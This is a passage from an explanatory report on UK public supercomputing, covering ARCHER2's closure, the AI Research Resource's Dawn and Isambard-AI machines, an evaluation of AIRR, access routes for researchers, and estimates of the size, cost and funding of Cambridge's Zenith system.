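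This explains why the replacement is late, but not why UKRI could not keep ARCHER2 running until it arrived. The government had already extended the service once, to November 2026. ARCHER2 occupied a different room from the one being prepared for the new machine, so space was not the obstacle. The system's age may have been a factor. The National Audit Office notes that suppliers become unwilling to support old systems, though it does not give that as the reason in this case. Running ARCHER2 for another year would also have meant paying for electricity and staff while UKRI was paying for the smaller machines.

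UKRI calls these machines National Compute Resources. It put £76 million into the first four, at Edinburgh, Birmingham, Cambridge and University College London, for equipment and five years of service up to 2031, according to ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research*. They were due to open by autumn 2026. UKRI later confirmed two more, at Bristol and at the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory.

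Edinburgh's share was £19.5 million to expand Cirrus, an existing EPCC supercomputer. Cirrus uses only CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in ordinary computers, and so did ARCHER2. That makes Cirrus a natural alternative for scientists whose programs would need rewriting to run on GPUs. But it is much smaller, with over 70,000 processor cores before the expansion compared with about 750,000 in ARCHER2, although the newer cores are faster.

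By early December, two weeks after the closure, UKRI had told some projects that they would move to the new machines. For everyone else, ARCHER2's list showed no access at Birmingham, Cambridge or University College London, no general access at Bristol, and access only for industry at the Hartree Centre. Cirrus was the only one of the six national machines that academics could apply to without a migration offer, although Chapman's claim about total capacity may prove correct.

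The largest simulations also need thousands of processors working closely together, so six computers in different cities cannot replace one big one, whatever their total capacity. Most research does not need a machine that large. Womersley estimated that for every problem requiring a full exascale computer, ten need a tenth of its power and a hundred need a hundredth. For the biggest jobs, the DSIT official Alexandra Jones pointed MPs to Jupiter in Germany, which British researchers can use through the EuroHPC partnership. They have to apply for time on it alongside scientists from the rest of Europe.

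## Dawn's record and the expansion at Cambridge

By January 2026 Dawn had supported more than 350 projects, according to DSIT's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026). In one, scientists are building AI tools to identify the parts of a tumour that a patient's immune system should attack, which could speed up the design of personalised cancer vaccines. The government promised £36 million for new AI chips at Cambridge in the same announcement. The money paid for a separate machine called Zenith, and by November the official AIRR page no longer mentioned Dawn.

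### What the evaluation found

The government hired London Economics in February 2025 to find out whether AIRR was meeting its objectives. Contracts Finder (2025), the official register of public contracts, gives the fee as about £265,000, roughly a thousandth of the cost of AIRR's first phase. The notice lists the objectives as greater scientific output, a skilled AI workforce, wider adoption of AI and "safer AI". BIST published the result in November 2026 as a baseline evaluation for later studies to measure against. The consultants surveyed users and studied the two machines' entry into service and first period of use. Their contract ended in March 2026, so they had at most eight months of AIRR's full service to study.

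Salmon reports that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. That total covers both Dawn and Isambard-AI. Dawn's count of 350 cannot be subtracted from it to find Isambard-AI's share, because the government did not limit that count to universities and Dawn had early users long before AIRR fully opened. Isambard-AI has more than five times as many GPUs as Dawn, so most of the computing behind AIRR's results probably took place in Bristol.

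Around two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. The great majority thought the benefits outweighed the time and resources they had spent getting access, but the computing is free, so the benefits did not have to be large. The first result is more interesting but hard to interpret, because an "innovation" could be anything from a working medical tool to a piece of prototype code. Users also have a reason to speak well of a service they hope to use again. The main problem is that a survey of users cannot show what they would have done without AIRR. Some would have rented chips or used a university cluster. Comparing successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out would better show what difference access made.

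London Economics also called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure, which often takes years to build. ARCHER2's 18-month delay supports that judgement.

Salmon's account of the evaluation includes no finding on "safer AI", which a user survey would measure poorly anyway. Better evidence would be the number of GPU hours used for safety research, or the faults that the AI Security Institute found in advanced models while using the machines.

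The consultants warned that, as the Sovereign AI Unit gives more computing time to start-ups, "demand indicators are starting to already appear constrained by system capacity". This will make later evaluations harder, because once a machine is full, the hours used cannot rise with demand. Officials will therefore also need to count the applications they reject.

Dawn is also slipping down the TOP500, the main international ranking of supercomputers. It fell from 92nd in November 2025 to 117th a year later because other operators had installed faster machines.

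### How researchers get time

The UK government listed three routes into AIRR in its June 2026 guidance, although one had already closed.

| Route | Who can apply | Largest award | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations, especially first-time users | 10,000 GPU hours over three months | Open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK firms developing AI products before launch | 20,000 GPU hours over three months | Open |
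| Innovator | Teams with larger projects, from universities, companies and other organisations | 150,000 GPU hours over six months (minimum 50,000) | Closed on 16 January 2026 |

Larger awards have come through occasional calls. In June 2026 the government published an open access call that used distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. According to the change log of *AI Research Resource* (2025), the service's official page, the government closed that call on 17 July and added another for cloud computing the same day. By November, the page's guidance listed only two routes, Gateway and Rapid Access. An academic who missed the summer calls could therefore get up to 10,000 GPU hours through these routes, enough to test an idea but seldom enough to train a large model.

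### What the £36 million bought

DSIT said in January that the money would increase AIRR's capacity "at Cambridge" sixfold, so the increase is relative to Dawn's capacity, not that of AIRR as a whole. DSIT did not give a unit or a number of chips. Dell supplied the servers and fitted them with AMD's MI355X GPUs, and StackHPC, a small British firm, supplied the software.

Cambridge had still not revealed Zenith's precise specification when it launched the machine in June, according to BeBeez's *Cambridge University launches £36m Zenith supercomputer* (2026), but a test result gives a good idea of its size. TOP500 (2026) lists a new Cambridge system with the same chips and 156,672 cores. Each of Zenith's servers, or nodes, has eight GPUs and two 64-core processors, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. Each GPU contains 256 compute units, which the ranking appears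 to count as cores. On that count, a node has 2,176 cores, so the listed system has exactly 72 nodes and 576 GPUs. The university may have left some nodes out of the test, so the full machine could be larger.

The price fits this estimate. Sunrise, a fusion research machine that shares Zenith's design, has 672 of the same GPUs, according to the UK Atomic Energy Authority's page *SUNRISE*. The government put £45 million into Sunrise, according to National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell*. That is about £67,000 per GPU, compared with £62,500 for Zenith if it has 576. Both figures include the cost of much more than the chips.

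UKAEA rates Sunrise at up to 6.76 AI exaflops, or about 10,000 trillion calculations a second per GPU. The per-GPU figure matches AMD's maximum 8-bit rating, which, like the official figure for Isambard-AI, depends on skipping zeros. At that rate Zenith's 576 GPUs would provide about 5.8 AI exaflops. Dawn has about 1.7, so Zenith would have about 3.4 times Dawn's capacity, and the two together about 4.4 times.

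Neither figure is six, but one MI355X is rated at almost exactly six times one of Dawn's Intel GPUs. DSIT may have compared single chips, or Zenith may have more GPUs than Cambridge tested. The claim does not hold for 64-bit work. Zenith scored 34.8 petaflops in the ranking test and came 68th in June. Dawn ranked four places below ARCHER2 in November 2025, so its score was just under ARCHER2's 19.5 petaflops. Zenith is therefore less than twice as fast as Dawn by this measure.

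Because the chips differ, an award of 10,000 GPU hours on Zenith could provide up to six times as much 8-bit calculation as the same award on Dawn.

Zenith's 5.8 AI exaflops would be about 1.4 per cent of the 420-exaflop target, or 2 per cent if the expansion really is sixfold. AIRR would have about 29 AI exaflops with Dawn and 27 without it, roughly a fifteenth of the target either way. The government would have to buy nearly 70 more machines of Zenith's size to close the gap.

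The cost per AI exaflop is more encouraging. Zenith's £36 million price works out to about £6.2 million, compared with £11 million in AIRR's first phase. The cost still has to fall by about another 60 per cent to reach the £2.5 million that the remaining budget allows.

### One machine, two budgets

Zenith is also Cambridge's National Compute Resource, one of the smaller UKRI machines meant to help cover the gap left by ARCHER2. The University of Cambridge asks researchers to acknowledge two grants for Zenith in their papers, one from AIRR and one from the National Compute Resource programme.

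Reportedly, £16 million of the £36 million came from DSIT and £20 million from UKRI. UKRI's £20 million is almost certainly the National Compute Resource grant. Edinburgh received £19.5 million of the £76 million for the first four of these machines. According to ITPro, University College London received the same amount and Birmingham received £18 million. That leaves £19 million for Cambridge, close to the reported £20 million. DSIT's £16 million would then be the AIRR share.

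The government had therefore presented the whole £36 million as an expansion of AIRR, although more than half of it seems to come from a general science programme. UKRI then announced its £76 million in March, so adding the two announcements together counts about £19 million twice. If computing time is divided in the same proportion as the funding, only about 44 per cent of Zenith belongs to AIRR, and Zenith's contribution to the twentyfold target falls from 5.8 AI exaflops to about 2.6, or 0.6 per cent of the target.

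Sharing the machine does help the many research groups that now combine simulation with AI. Some, for example, train a model on the results of a slow physics program so that it can predict new results quickly. They can run both stages on Zenith without moving large amounts of data to another site.

### Moving code between chips

AIRR now uses GPUs from Intel, Nvidia and AMD. This follows Clifford's advice, and Narayan said the AMD purchase would make the country's computing more resilient. With three vendors' GPUs, though, users may have to adapt their programs each time they change machine.

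A program controls a GPU through software from the chip's maker: CUDA for Nvidia, ROCm for AMD and oneAPI for Intel. Most AI researchers use these indirectly through PyTorch, a free library that translates their instructions for each type of chip. PyTorch uses the label "cuda" for both Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, so code for Nvidia chips generally runs on Zenith unchanged, according to the university's guide. The label for Intel's GPUs is "xpu", so Dawn's users will need to change it to "cuda" wherever it appears and replace any add-ons that work only on Intel hardware.

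Researchers who write their own low-level GPU code have more to do, because they must translate CUDA or Intel code into a form that AMD's compiler accepts and then rebuild it for the MI355X. Automatic tools can handle much of the translation from CUDA. But code tuned for one chip may run slowly on another, and fixing that can take far longer than getting the program to run.

Zenith's users also have to set up much of their own software, because Cambridge provides no central collection of Python packages. Torchrun, a common tool for starting PyTorch jobs, works on only one node at a time because communication between nodes fails. The university recommends two other ways to launch larger jobs. Many projects will need only one node, since its eight GPUs have a total of 2.3 terabytes of memory. A 70-billion-parameter model stored in 16-bit numbers takes up 140 gigabytes and would fit on a single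 GPU.

These difficulties are modest for an established group with a long award, but they matter more to a newcomer on the Gateway route, who has three months to learn the system and produce a result.

### A late opening

The new machine, Zenith, opened to its first early-access users in August 2026 rather than in spring. By June Cambridge had installed enough of it to run the ranking test, and launched it on 10 June with AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, and a government minister, James Frith. But in an early version of its guide the University of Cambridge warned that Zenith was "not yet available for projects". On 4 August the Edinburgh service Cirrus (2026) announced that it was the only one of the six National Compute Resources already running.

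The delay was short by the standards of public supercomputers. In the University of Cambridge's *Zenith*, the computing team describes 18 months of intense work before the launch, so the work began around the end of 2024, a year before ministers announced the money. Lord Markham had warned that a Treasury business case alone would take at least 18 months. But Zenith is a small project on an established site, and much larger machines will need new buildings and grid connections.

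Zenith has opened gradually. DSIT and UKRI decide who gets access, and users must wait for confirmation before logging in. In early December it was still closed to general science users without a migration offer.

Power and cooling have limited computing at Cambridge too. The University of Cambridge's *West Cambridge Data Centre Upgrade and Planned Disruption* sets out works from June 2025 to December 2026. In March 2026 the centre could support 1.3 megawatts of equipment, and the university planned to raise the main hall's capacity to 1.8 megawatts in April. The upgrade involved repeated interruptions. When a cooling unit failed in August 2025, three weeks after AIRR's full launch, the university suspended its computing service for a weekend and took two weeks to close the incident. It also planned to switch Dawn off in April 2026 while moving equipment to the new supply.

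As of March, the university had provisionally scheduled one more shutdown of up to eight days, starting on 8 December. If Dawn is off for all eight days, its users will lose nearly 200,000 GPU hours, more than the largest award on the Innovator route.

### The new laboratory and Dawn's future

At Zenith's launch, Cambridge, AMD and Dell also announced the Sovereign AI Innovation Lab (SAIL), which the university's Research Computing Service will host. Despite the similar name, it has no formal link to the government's Sovereign AI Unit. It is meant for researchers, hospitals, public bodies and companies to build and test AI tools on computers in the UK, with open-source software. The IET, the professional body for engineers, described the announcement as "plans to establish" the laboratory, so the lab had not yet opened.

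AMD says the project will advance "open and interoperable" AI technologies. However, the laboratory will use AMD's hardware, and AMD stands to gain if British researchers become used to writing software for its chips. Open software would make it easier for researchers to switch to other makers' machines, provided that someone pays to test it on them.

Dawn's position is less clear. In January ITPro's *Dawn, one of the UK’s most powerful supercomputers* reported that AMD's chips would power Dawn itself, suggesting they would replace its Intel chips. The government's press release encouraged this reading. It quoted a Dell executive, who spoke of integrating the AMD chips "into the DAWN supercomputer", and John Aston, a senior figure at the university, who welcomed an expansion of "Cambridge's DAWN supercomputer". When the University of Cambridge republished Aston's statement, it left out the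 word "DAWN".

The university's version has proved more accurate. Zenith has its own login system and GPUs, and Cambridge's guide to Zenith still lists Dawn as a separate service. Nothing in the guide suggests that engineers removed Dawn's Intel chips to make room for AMD's.

The government may nevertheless be withdrawing Dawn from AIRR. On 25 August, when officials added AMD to the list of partners, AIRR's page, *AI Research Resource*, still named Dawn as Cambridge's machine. By November it named Zenith instead, although Intel remained a partner. Officials may have stopped offering Dawn to new applicants, or they may just be advertising the newer machine.

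Neither the government nor the university has announced a retirement date for Dawn. The closest to a commitment is the government's statement, in its June guidance, that it will have invested about £350 million in the "Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR clusters" by 2030. This suggests continued spending at both sites but does not guarantee that Dawn's Intel GPUs will run until then.

Electricity could force an earlier decision. Sunrise draws 1.4 megawatts, so Zenith, with fewer GPUs, probably needs about 1.2. BeBeez reports that Zenith is at the university's Ray Dolby Centre, which also hosted the launch. If Zenith is instead in the West Cambridge hall with Dawn, it would use about two-thirds of the enlarged supply, leaving roughly 0.6 megawatts for Dawn and the university's other research computers.
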